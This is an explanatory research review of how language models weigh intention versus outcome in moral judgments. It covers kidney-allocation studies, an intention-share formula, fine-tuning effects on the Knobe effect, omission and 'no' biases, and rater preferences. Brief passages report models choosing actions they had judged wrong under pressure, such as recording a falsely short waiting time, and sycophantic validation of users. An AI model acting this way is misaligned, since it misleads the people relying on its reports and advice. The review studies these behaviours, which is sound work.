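Most models preferred to choose between the two patients at random. They also agreed more strongly than people did that it would be unfair to decide based on Patient B's habits (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale). Among the exceptions, Llama-4-Scout chose Patient A almost every time, which makes it harsher toward Patient B than people were.

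Models and people agreed less about responsibility than the answers to the first question suggest. Models without extended reasoning held Patient B less responsible than people did, both for the illness and for missing out on the kidney. Both kinds of model were also much less willing to say that missing out was the patient's "fault" than to say the patient was responsible for it, while people answered about the same for either word. Some of the models' restraint therefore appears before the decision about the kidney, in how they respond to questions that sound accusatory.

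Hosseini and colleagues argue that the models are following a principle of equal treatment and not just avoiding a controversial choice. They examined written reasoning from models that held Patient B highly responsible but chose at random. In most of it, the model first acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of fairness. This is reasonable evidence that the models connected the two questions, but weaker evidence of where the principle comes from, because training that discourages a model from disfavouring patients could also teach it to call such a choice unfair. The models' position is respectable in medical ethics, where experts disagree about whether past behaviour should count.

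None of this shows that the models favour intentions. The kidney experiment measures neither an intention effect nor an outcome effect, because Patient B never means to harm anyone and the illness is the same in every version. A model's reluctance to punish need not change its intention share either. Suppose people add 4 points of punishment if Grace meant to kill her friend and 2 points if the friend died, which gives an intention share of 67%. A model half as willing to punish would add 2 points and 1 point, so its share would also be 67%, even though it would seem much more forgiving about the death. The share would rise only if the model reduced punishment for bad outcomes by a larger proportion than punishment for bad intentions.

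The researchers also varied what Patient B knew, which is closer to a test of mental states. The patient either knew that the habit could cause kidney failure, didn't know but could easily have found out, or didn't know because the information was hard to get and most people in the community didn't know either. People's ratings of responsibility and fault hardly changed across these versions. The models treated the patient who could easily have found out almost like the one who knew, but held the patient who couldn't easily have known much less responsible. Models without extended reasoning gave Patient A the kidney 37.4% of the time when Patient B had known of the danger and 12.6% when Patient B could not easily have known. The models were about as lenient when either a person or an AI system had wrongly told Patient B that the habit was safe.

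One factor in the path model is whether the person could have foreseen the harm. In the kidney story, language models gave this factor more weight than people did. A language model that does the same with accidents would excuse Grace if somebody else had put poison in a jar labelled "sugar". But if it also judges risks with hindsight, as the models of 2023 did, it could judge many other accidents more harshly than people do, because it would treat the harm as a sign that the person should have known.

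## How intention and outcome combine in a model's verdict

The stories about the kidney patients and the flood never vary the agent's intention, so measuring an intention share requires all four versions of a story like Grace's: the neutral act, the accident, the attempt and the intentional harm. If people and a model rate the same four versions, researchers can calculate from the ratings whether the model gives intention more or less weight than people do.

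### Calculating the tilt

Four ratings allow two comparisons in which only Grace's intention turns bad, one between the versions where her friend survives and one between those where her friend dies. The intention effect is the average of the two differences:

intention effect = [(attempt − neutral) + (intentional harm − accident)] ÷ 2

The outcome effect averages the two comparisons in which only the result changes:

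outcome effect = [(accident − neutral) + (intentional harm − attempt)] ÷ 2

Dividing the intention effect by the sum of the two gives the intention share, and subtracting people's share from the model's gives the tilt. The interaction shows whether the result matters equally for innocent and malicious agents:

interaction = (intentional harm − attempt) − (accident − neutral)

The interaction between intention and outcome is zero if the death worsens the verdict by the same amount whether or not Grace meant to kill. It is negative if the death worsens the verdict less when she meant to kill.

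Suppose people and a model rate how wrong the four acts are, from 1 to 7. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Accident | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Attempt | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Intentional harm | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Intention effect | 3.75 | 5.2 |
| Outcome effect | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| Interaction | −0.5 | 0 |
| Intention share | 75% | about 90% |

This model tilts towards intentions by about 15 percentage points. Compared with people, it gives half as much weight to the death and more weight to Grace's intention.

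The share has a simpler form. When one adds the two effects, the attempt and the accident cancel out, which leaves only the gap between intentional harm and the neutral act. It follows that

intention share = ½ + (attempt − accident) ÷ [2 × (intentional harm − neutral)]

For the people in the table, the share is ½ + 2.5 ÷ 10, or 75%. A judge who rates attempts and accidents equally has a share of 50%, and one who rates accidents as worse, as the Yasawans did, has a lower one.

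Two models can therefore have the same share but different ratings. A model that matched the people in the table except for rating the accident 2.0 would have a share of 85%, and so would a model that differed only in rating the attempt 6.5. The first model rates accidents more leniently than people do, while the second rates a failed poisoning much like a successful one. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a vase they have knocked over would notice only the first difference. A model that was one point harsher than people on both the accident and the attempt would still have the human share of 75%, so researchers should publish all four ratings along with the share.

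Psychologists already use the four versions to find where groups of people differ in their judgments. In *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, adolescents living in institutions judged accidental harm less permissible than a control group did. The two groups did not differ significantly on harmless acts done with innocent intentions, a contrast that a single score for moral severity would have hidden.

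Real human ratings also show why the comparison has to use the same stories. In *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*, participants rated how permissible the four acts were, with higher numbers meaning milder verdicts. On average, they gave the neutral act 5.86, the accident 3.48, the attempt 2.32 and the successful harm 1.29. The intention effect is about 2.9 and the outcome effect about 1.7, so intention's share is about 63%. In Cushman's wrongness ratings, it was roughly 88%. Different stories and questions can therefore move the human share by about 25 points, more than the tilt in the invented example.

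Intention and outcome interacted strongly in the same ratings. Harm lowered permissibility by 2.38 points when the agent was innocent, but by only 1.03 when the agent intended harm. Experiments that use only innocent agents, like those on the flood and the bath, will therefore tend to find a larger outcome effect than experiments that average over good and bad intentions. Part of this interaction may come from the scale, though, because ratings of successful harm seem to have bunched near the bottom, with little room to fall further.

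### When exaggeration looks like a tilt

Some models respond more strongly than people to both intention and outcome. Doubling both human effects in the table, to 7.5 and 2.5, leaves intention's share at 75%, so a model like this doesn't favour intentions more than people do. General harshness doesn't change the share either, because adding half a point to all four ratings changes neither effect.

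Effects of 7.5 and 2.5 don't fit on a scale from 1 to 7. If a model doubles the distance of each human rating from the midpoint, 4, its ratings should be −1, 2, 7 and 9, but the scale limits them to 1, 2, 7 and 7. The intention effect becomes 5.5, the outcome effect 0.5, and intention's share about 92%. This apparent tilt is larger than the one in the table, even though the model weighs intention and outcome just as people do. Because the attempt already gets the highest possible rating, the death can't be rated as worse.

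There is evidence that models exaggerate in this way. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o to predict how people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, then compared the predictions with average ratings from 940 people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the models' predictions were more favourable than people's ratings for good and neutral acts, and less favourable for bad ones. One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. An average over hundreds of people tends to take more values than a single prediction, so this comparison overstates how crude the models are. But a model that uses only nine scores may well give an attempted crime and a completed one the same score.

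The predictions correlated highly with the human ratings, even though they differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. In the invented table, too, the model's four ratings correlate with people's at 0.98 despite the tilt. A model that ignored outcomes completely and rated the four acts 1, 1, 7 and 7 would still reach 0.95. These correlations are high mainly because both the model and people put poisoning a friend at one end of the scale and sweetening the friend's coffee at the other. Llama's character ratings in Wu and Dreher's whistleblowing experiment are a real case of the same problem.

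### The nearest experiments

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests models from 2025 or 2026 on all four versions and compares their answers with people's. One reason may be that researchers have mostly tested whether models reach the same verdicts as people, which a model can do without weighing intention and outcome the way people do. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, and they criticize existing evaluations for focusing on whether models match human judgments of carefully curated scenarios.

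An early exception is *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of which features of a story drive the verdict. The researchers took 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers and asked 25 people per dilemma whether the protagonist's choice was permissible. Two experts labelled the stories for five factors, including whether the harm was a means or a side effect and whether it would have happened anyway. For each factor, the researchers calculated a difference in means. If 60% of answers were "permissible" when the harm was inevitable and 45% were when it was avoidable, the effect of inevitability would be 15 percentage points. The intention effect is also a difference in means.

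GPT-4 came closest to people overall, but it matched the human answer ("yes", "no" or divided) on only 42% of the stories. People generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, but none of the models clearly shared this preference. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared the human reluctance to permit harm by personal force, such as pushing someone. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1 were much more likely than the other models to permit harm that would have happened anyway. When the researchers read the larger models' explanations for answers that differed from people's, they had the impression that these models followed fixed principles and chose the same action whatever the circumstances.

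On the usual philosophical account, a person who uses a death as a means intends that death. Models whose verdicts don't depend on whether a death is a means or a side effect give less weight to intention, in the sense used in trolley problems, than people do. This is only weak evidence against a tilt toward intention. Nie and colleagues collected existing stories instead of writing each one in two versions, so the stories with side effects may also differ from the others in, for example, how many people die. Like other trolley problems, these dilemmas also have no equivalent of Grace's innocent mistake.

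In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) solved the first problem by having GPT-4 write every story in eight versions. In one story, an architect named Noor has the chance to renovate a park, which will close a place that local people love. The versions vary whether the closure is necessary for the improvement or a by-product of it, whether a city mandate would have caused it anyway, and whether Noor renovates the park herself or fails to stop a colleague from doing so. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and 100 people rated ten such stories on how permissible the act was and whether the agent intended the bad result.

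Like people, both models rated harm as less permissible and more intentional when it was a means to an end or was avoidable. GPT-4 therefore made the distinction here that had been missing in *MoCa*. But the ratings of intention and permissibility were less closely related in the models than in people. If models favoured intentions, we would expect a closer relationship than in people, with the acts they rated most intentional standing out more sharply as impermissible.

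However, a weak correlation doesn't always mean that intention has little weight. For a straight-line relationship, ignoring the sign,

correlation = slope × (spread of intention ratings ÷ spread of permissibility ratings)

The slope is how much permissibility changes for each extra point of intention. If a model has the same slope as people and the same spread in permissibility, but its intention ratings vary half as much, its correlation will be half theirs. Something like this probably happened, because the models often gave a neutral answer instead of judging intention, or chose the lowest possible rating. Fränken and colleagues blame this low variation for the models' poor agreement with people about intention. Claude also answered each question only five times. The result is evidence against a tilt, but it would be stronger if the models had judged intention more often.

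### Deliberate action, knowledge and duty

Yu and colleagues provide the only evidence from late 2026, and it concerns what happens inside the models. Besides deliberate action, which they call intention, they trained probes to detect four other considerations from psychological theories of blame:

- whether the agent acted freely
- whether the agent knew, or should have known, what might happen
- whether the agent was able to prevent it
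- whether the agent had a duty to prevent it.

In one story, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader and the soldier who fires both know, and the strike injures the workers. The model has to judge how much responsibility and how much blame each of the three bears.

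The probes were best at detecting deliberate action and duty. Their accuracy approached 90% in three of the five models, where guessing would give 50%, but was lower for foreknowledge. The steering experiments had a similar result. A push along a probe's direction passed the test if, for most stories, it moved the verdict the predicted way compared with no push, a push in a random direction, and a push along a probe trained on scrambled labels. At 60% and 80% of the way through the network, deliberate action and duty passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame. Foreknowledge passed for both questions in the Llama models, but only for responsibility in the Qwen models.

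Grace stirs in the powder deliberately in all four versions of the coffee story, so the consistent influence of deliberate action on blame does not show that models judge by intentions. The poisoner differs from the friend with the sugar in what she believes. Of the five considerations, foreknowledge is the closest to that belief, and it influenced blame less consistently. Duty influenced blame as consistently as deliberate action did. Duty matters even for accidents, as in the path model of blame, so a model that relied heavily on it could be severe with a parent or supervisor who caused harm without meaning to.

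The test shows only whether each of these influences exists, not how large it is, so it can't establish whether a model weighs them differently from people. Every story ends badly, so the test can't detect an effect of outcome. The five models are also small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the leading chatbots may work differently.

### Labels and familiar sentences

Even a complete set of four stories can produce a false result if the model responds to how the researcher presents them. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment in which models choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each prompt describes two possible crashes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the experimenter uses thousands of these choices to estimate nine preferences, such as for sparing the young over the old or pedestrians over passengers.

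With the original wording, Llama 2 gave nearly the same results as before. Oh and Demberg then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", and almost all of the preferences reversed. The model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. When they swapped the original labels instead, it strongly preferred Case 1, whatever that case contained.

These habits looked like moral preferences because the original experiment split its characters unevenly between the two labels. If old people appear more often under "Case 2", a model that tends to choose "Case 1" will seem to have a preference about age. On a balanced set of dilemmas, some models showed no significant preference on several of the nine dimensions. An experiment on intentions could have the same flaw if it always presented the accident first and the attempt second.

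Ratings of single stories are safer in this respect, since a general bias toward high numbers raises all four ratings and cancels out in the subtraction. But the bias might not be equally strong in all four versions, and the only way to find out is to reverse the scale. Models newer than Llama 2, which dates from 2023, probably handle labels more consistently, but presentation still matters. In the forum experiment by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, dropping the instructions changed more than half of the verdicts.

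Familiar wording causes a different error, which can make a model look indifferent to intentions. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or a single letter in each of 30 moral situations from published experiments, so that the sentence looked much the same but meant something else. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered sentences from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). In two of the pairs, the visible act stays the same and only the purpose changes.

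| What the person does | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cuts off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Finds an expensive briefcase and looks for its owner | 3.36 | 3.64 |
| Finds an expensive briefcase and looks for its key | −0.47 | 3.74 |

The change of purpose moved people's ratings by more than three points and the model's by a tenth of a point at most. Intention therefore appears to have almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini's ratings, but they changed just as little after many edits that had nothing to do with purpose. The model rated closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito almost as harshly as closing it on an elderly neighbour. Across all 30 pairs, its ratings of the original and altered sentences correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models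 respond to similar wording and not to differences in meaning.

Some of the altered sentences are so odd that a reader might take them for misprints, although the instructions told both people and models that strange wording was not an error. The larger Llama 3.1 70B was also more responsive, and its two sets of ratings correlated at 0.80, which was not significantly different from the human figure. Current models presumably read such sentences better still. Newer models passed the rewording check by Liu and colleagues, but this doesn't rule out that they repeat remembered answers. The check kept the meaning of the tasks the same, so a model that repeats a remembered answer would pass it but fail a test that changes the meaning, such as the one with the beard.

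Arbel argues that an experimenter can avoid the effect of memorized answers by measuring the difference between two versions of a story, since anything the versions share will cancel out. That works when memory shifts both answers equally. But if a model gives the remembered answer to both versions, the difference is zero, even if the model would have judged the second version differently on a fresh reading. The coffee story carries the opposite risk, because all four versions and their usual ranking have been in print since 2007. A model could reproduce the human pattern from memory and hide a bias that would appear in a new story.

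### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test would begin with about 40 unpublished stories, each in four versions. The narrator would state what the agent wanted and believed, and chance would decide the outcome after the act, as in the welding story. The innocent versions would also have to describe what care the agent took. Otherwise a model might assume more or less negligence than readers did in *They Should Have Known Better*, the study of the driver and the leaf pile. Most of the harms should be moderate, such as a burnt hand or a ruined coat, to keep the ratings away from the ends of the scale.

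Each person would read one version of each story, and the model would get every story in a new conversation. Separate groups would answer questions about wrongness, blame and punishment, and the model would see the same wording. Hosseini and colleagues found that models, unlike people, answer differently when a question says "fault" instead of "responsibility", so even a near-synonym could create a spurious difference between models and people. Half of the questions would list the scale in reverse order. Because the relative weight people give to intention and outcome varies between societies, participants should come from more than one country.

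After giving a verdict, everyone would say how likely the harm had been, how careful the agent had been, and what the agent had wanted. The first two answers would help show how much of the outcome effect comes from the kind of hindsight that Kneer and Skoczeń found in people. The third would show whether a model is lenient towards a failed poisoner because it rates her malice as low.

Ratings alone could not rule out exaggeration, so the test needs a second kind of question. People and models could read two stories with different characters and say who behaved worse, with each pair shown in both orders. A statistician can use many such choices to place all the acts on an open-ended scale, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. Because the scale is open-ended, there is always room to rank a completed crime above an attempt. Models' answers tend to vary less than people's,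 but that would mostly stretch the whole scale by one factor, which leaves the share unchanged. The method fails if the model always picks the same character in every pair, so some of the acts have to be close in seriousness.

The number of stories matters more than the number of answers. Suppose the true tilt varies between stories with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With eight stories, the average would have a margin of error of about 13 points, too wide to detect even the tilt in the invented table with much confidence. With 40 stories, the margin would be about 5 points. Asking the model the same eight questions a thousand times would measure its answers to those stories very precisely but give little information about any others.

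If the model's share exceeded people's by more than the margin of error in both the ratings and the paired choices, the model would favour intentions more than people do. A difference that appeared only in the ratings would probably come from exaggeration at the ends of the scale. To test whether the model also accepts stated intentions too readily, the researchers could add versions in which the agent claims an innocent intention and the narrator neither confirms nor denies it. If the model judged this agent as leniently as one whose innocence the narrator had established, it would be treating the claim as true, and the human ratings would show whether it did so more than people do.

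## Where the weighting comes from

The test with 40 stories could show that a model favours intentions, but not why. There are three main explanations. The model may have learned the weighting from its pretraining text. It may have learned it during fine-tuning, because the people who compared answers preferred charitable ones. Or it may just be giving polite, lenient answers to the user. Since users tend to describe their own intentions as good, this leniency could easily be mistaken for giving more weight to intentions.

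| Explanation | In the base model | After fine-tuning | When the person judged isn't the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The tilt is already there | It changes little | No difference |
| Preference data | There is little or no tilt | A tilt appears or grows | No difference |
| Politeness | Users get little special leniency | Users get more leniency | The leniency fades |

Politeness is compatible with the other two explanations, because a model has to learn its manners somewhere, most likely in fine-tuning.

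Nobody seems to have measured the intention share of a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same stories. The available evidence concerns related habits, such as calling side effects intentional or preferring inaction. Experiments directly support fine-tuning as a cause of several of these habits. The narrower claim that raters reward forgiving verdicts has only indirect support, and the idea that Western text makes models favour intentions is a conjecture.

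### The Knobe effect before and after fine-tuning

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli compared base and fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. They used 80 short scenarios about side effects, half harmful and half helpful. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows it will kill babies and doesn't care. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally.

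Each version answered every scenario 283 times, to match the number of people in an earlier study that used the scenarios. The researchers varied the temperature slightly between runs to get a spread of answers. They measured the Knobe effect as the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

| Model | Base: harm | Base: help | Base: effect | Fine-tuned: harm | Fine-tuned: help | Fine-tuned: effect |
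|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

The effect grew in every model. It also rose from about zero in two smaller ones, to 1.70 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 3.08 in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The effect was 3.15 in 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios. The fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models showed about half the human effect, and only the two larger Gemma models exceeded it.

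The three fine-tuned Gemma models all showed a much larger effect than the others, whatever their size. That could come from Google's pretraining text or from its fine-tuning, since models in a family tend to share both.

### Patching in the base model's activations

Raimondi and colleagues then looked for the part of the network responsible. Each layer of a model adds something to the activations it receives from the one before. Their procedure, called layer patching, works as follows:

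1. Give the same scenario to the base model and the fine-tuned model.
2. Stop at a chosen layer and copy the base model's activations there.
3. Put them in place of the fine-tuned model's activations at the same layer.
4. Let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers finish the calculation and produce a rating.
5. Repeat for all the scenarios, calculate the Knobe effect, and move on to the next layer.

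Patching the most effective layer reduced the effect from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 9B. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias, that it is located in a few middle and late layers, and that a patch can remove it with little damage to the model's other abilities.

The patch changes more than one layer, however. The activations at a layer contain the results of all the computation so far, so replacing them all discards what every earlier fine-tuned layer computed. The patched model effectively uses the base model's layers up to the patch and the fine-tuned model's layers after it. Patching at the last layer would leave something close to the base model, which hardly shows the effect anyway. A patch that removes the effect therefore doesn't show that the effect was located at that layer.

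The patched Mistral's test results also look like a hybrid's. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the base model scored 43%, the fine-tuned model 56% and the patched model 46%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, they scored 59%, 53% and 59%. The patched model scored close to the base model on both tests. Its average over four tests is nearly the same as the fine-tuned model's only because a large loss on one test offsets a large gain on another.

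The hybrid did not show the Knobe effect, which suggests that the earlier fine-tuned layers contribute to it. If fine-tuning had only taught the later layers to express an opinion the model already had, the hybrid should still have shown the effect. But a hybrid that gave every scenario the same rating would also show no effect, and the tests of general ability don't rule this out because they don't involve ratings.

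### Whether base models can use a rating scale

The small effects in the base models are also hard to interpret. A model that wrote random whole numbers from 0 to 10 would average 5 for both harmful and helpful side effects, and the base models' averages in the table all lie between 3.5 and 5.6. Suppose a base model rated side effects exactly as people do in one answer out of ten and wrote a random number in the other nine. Its Knobe effect would be a tenth of the human one, or about 0.3, which is in the middle of the range that Raimondi and colleagues found. We therefore can't tell from their data whether a base model lacks the bias or has it but rarely gives a meaningful rating.

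Base models often fail at such tasks. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) collected advice and other free-form answers from three series of models at successive training stages, and used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each answer was coherent and addressed the user's situation. Only 15% to 48% of the base models' answers passed, compared with over 90% for most of the later versions. Wu and Shi's comparison of Gemma with its base model was also uninformative.

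The form of the prompt can also create a false difference. Raimondi and colleagues used one format throughout, ending in "Answer:", which keeps the wording constant but may suit one version better than the other. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared what open models judge to be right with what they do when placed in the same situation. When nothing was at stake, leaving out the markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's own reversed the direction of the difference in two models fine-tuned by the research institute Ai2, but not in Meta's Llama.

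Researchers can partly check for these problems by looking at the probability a model assigns to each answer. Reblitz-Richardson required base models to put at least half of their probability on the listed options, and treated lower figures as a sign that the model wasn't answering the question. A similar check on the numbers from 0 to 10 would show whether the base Llama was rating Bill at all.

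Even a perfect measurement of the Knobe effect would show only when a model calls an act intentional, not how much weight the model gives to intention in its verdict. The effect also conflicts with the view that models are charitable, because fine-tuning made the models more likely to call harm intentional. If anything, such a model would judge Grace more harshly if she foresaw her friend's death without wanting it.

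### Omission bias and the habit of saying no

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied two other biases. Omission bias is a preference for inaction over action, even when acting would do more good. Yes–no bias is a tendency to favour either "yes" or "no" however the question is worded. Their first experiment compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work or save water in a drought. The models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more than people did. They did so again in the next two experiments, with 474 and 491 people, where most models also tended to answer "no".

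The third experiment used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts, each worded in two opposite ways. For example, a user might ask whether to leave a call to help a roommate, or whether to stay on the call instead of helping. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

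*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the fourth experiment, which examined the source of these biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur did not.

Including Centaur makes this a better comparison than one between only a base model and a chatbot. Centaur was trained on people's answers in experiments, so it should be able to answer experimental questions, and its lack of bias is unlikely to come from misunderstanding the format. Centaur is also fine-tuned, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the bias. The bias seems to come from training a model to behave like a good chatbot. However, Centaur may have lost a bias by learning to imitate people, so its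 results don't prove that the base model was free of one. Cheung and colleagues describe the results as "some evidence", and the comparison involves only one family of models.

Omission bias affects which action a model chooses, so it does little to explain how a model would judge Grace. The tendency to answer "no" matters more because it can look like forgiveness. Suppose a model answers "no" 65% of the time, whichever way a question about Grace's blame is worded. It would clear her in 65% of its answers to "Is Grace to blame?" but blame her in 65% of its answers to "Is Grace free of blame?" Reddit users who ask whether they were in the wrong are asking the first kind of question, so a chatbot with this tendency would clear many of them however it assessed their intentions.

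### Evidence for pretraining

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, provide the main evidence on the other side. In a procedure they call cross-tuning, they trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran each combination three times with different random settings. If biases come from the instruction data, the two models trained on Tulu-2 should have similar biases, but if they come from pretraining, OLMo should have similar biases whether it was trained on Tulu-2 or Flan.

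The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. They treated each model's 32 scores as a point and calculated the distances between points. Models with different bases were on average 12% further apart than models with the same base. Models trained on different instructions were only 4% further apart than models trained on the same ones. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned also grouped by base model.

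Itzhak and colleagues compared biases in OLMo and T5 before and after the models' original fine-tuning. The base models mostly scored near zero. One of the biases was the tendency to accept a logically valid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. After fine-tuning, the score for this bias went from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo and from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5. The researchers suggest that pretraining leaves a latent tendency, which fine-tuning then brings out.

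If they are right, an effect that first appears after fine-tuning could still originate in pretraining. Raimondi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the Knobe effect. They think the asymmetry is probably present in the pretraining text, but that a base model, which predicts many kinds of writing, is not trained to apply it consistently until fine-tuning rewards consistent judgments.

Cross-tuning has limits as evidence. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as pretraining text, so the text may not explain why models with the same base are similar. The controlled experiment varied only instruction tuning and included no preference training. The difference of 12% is also modest, and the benchmark did not test how models weigh intentions against outcomes.

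Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest that pretraining doesn't determine everything. Meta and Ai2 each fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model, and the two versions behaved differently in 248 scenarios involving pressure. In one, Dana's hospital will lose a bonus, and she may lose her job, unless she records an average waiting time shorter than the true one. Meta's version tended to choose actions that it had judged wrong when asked about them as an observer. Ai2's version, Tulu 3, showed no detectable gap between its choices and its judgments. Since both versions started from the same weights, the difference must come from fine-tuning.

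### Instruction tuning and preference training

The preference explanation holds only if preference training produces the weighting, or at least adds to the effect of instruction tuning. Raimondi and colleagues leave it to future research to separate the two effects.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' positions changed during training by saving copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout the process. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o sorted the answers into support, neutral and oppose. Instruction tuning changed the models' positions quickly. When a small Llama trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model became 15 points more supportive when trained on Alpaca,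 a set of machine-written instructions. The models were largely copying their training data. In the samples checked, 72% of WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca answers were supportive.

Preference training on two popular datasets changed these positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change "minimal to no value drift", which is a little strong, since support on climate change rose by 20 points under one method and 27 under another. Most changes were smaller. Training probably had little effect because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed mainly in length, tone or style. When the researchers wrote new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, direct preference optimization, a common method, raised support on immigration by 53 points. Another method, PPO, which penalizes a model for moving far from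 its starting point, still changed almost nothing.

The same would apply to verdicts on accidents. If both candidate answers forgive Grace, a rater who picks the warmer one teaches the model to be warm, but not whether to forgive her. Preference training could make the model give more weight to intentions only if raters often compared a forgiving and an unforgiving answer to the same case and consistently chose the forgiving one.

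A slight lean in the training data may be enough to produce a weighting, though. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey questions that divide Americans by party, education or religion. They varied the share of answers that matched one group's majority view from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. On reworded versions of the questions, the models' answers were more lopsided than the training data. When 70% of the training answers matched one group's view, for example, the models gave that group's answer more than 70% of the time.

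The exaggeration was stronger when training ended with instruction tuning or direct preference optimization than when it ended with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. It largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On topics outside the training data, the models shifted in the same direction, but less. Later training on a balanced dataset with direct preference optimization left most of a model's earlier lean intact, whereas a second round of instruction tuning removed it.

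These are opinions on public questions, not verdicts on individuals, but if moral verdicts work the same way, example answers that are only slightly more forgiving than the public could produce a clearly more forgiving model. The examples could also come from another model, as in WildChat, and pass on that model's tendencies.

### What raters reward

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in the preference data itself. They trained a network to find consistent differences between the two answers that raters compare, then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for answer length. The table lists the features closest to charity or hedging.

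| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 points |
| PRISM | Refuses to give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical advice | +10 points |
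| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 points |

PRISM's raters disliked both definite opinions and a refusal to give any, while Reddit users preferred firm answers, so raters don't reward hedging in general. The preferences for encouragement and for leaving out criticism come closest to a preference for charitable verdicts, but Movva and colleagues caution that these are correlations. We can also infer little about how raters want a model to judge a careless driver from their preference for an optimistic answer about holiday plans.

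*ELEPHANT* (2025), a sycophancy benchmark paper, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Accepting the framing is closer to taking the user's side than emotional validation is, because an answer can say "I understand why you were upset" and still conclude that the user was wrong.

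*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that preferred answers in three datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A model trained on such data might learn to validate only people who deserve it, or to validate everyone.

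The analyses suggest that raters prefer a gentle manner. They do not show that raters prefer verdicts based on intentions, because none of them compared an answer that excuses an accident with one that condemns it. Developers also influence models at this stage by writing guidance on how the models should behave and training them to follow it.

### Politeness towards the user

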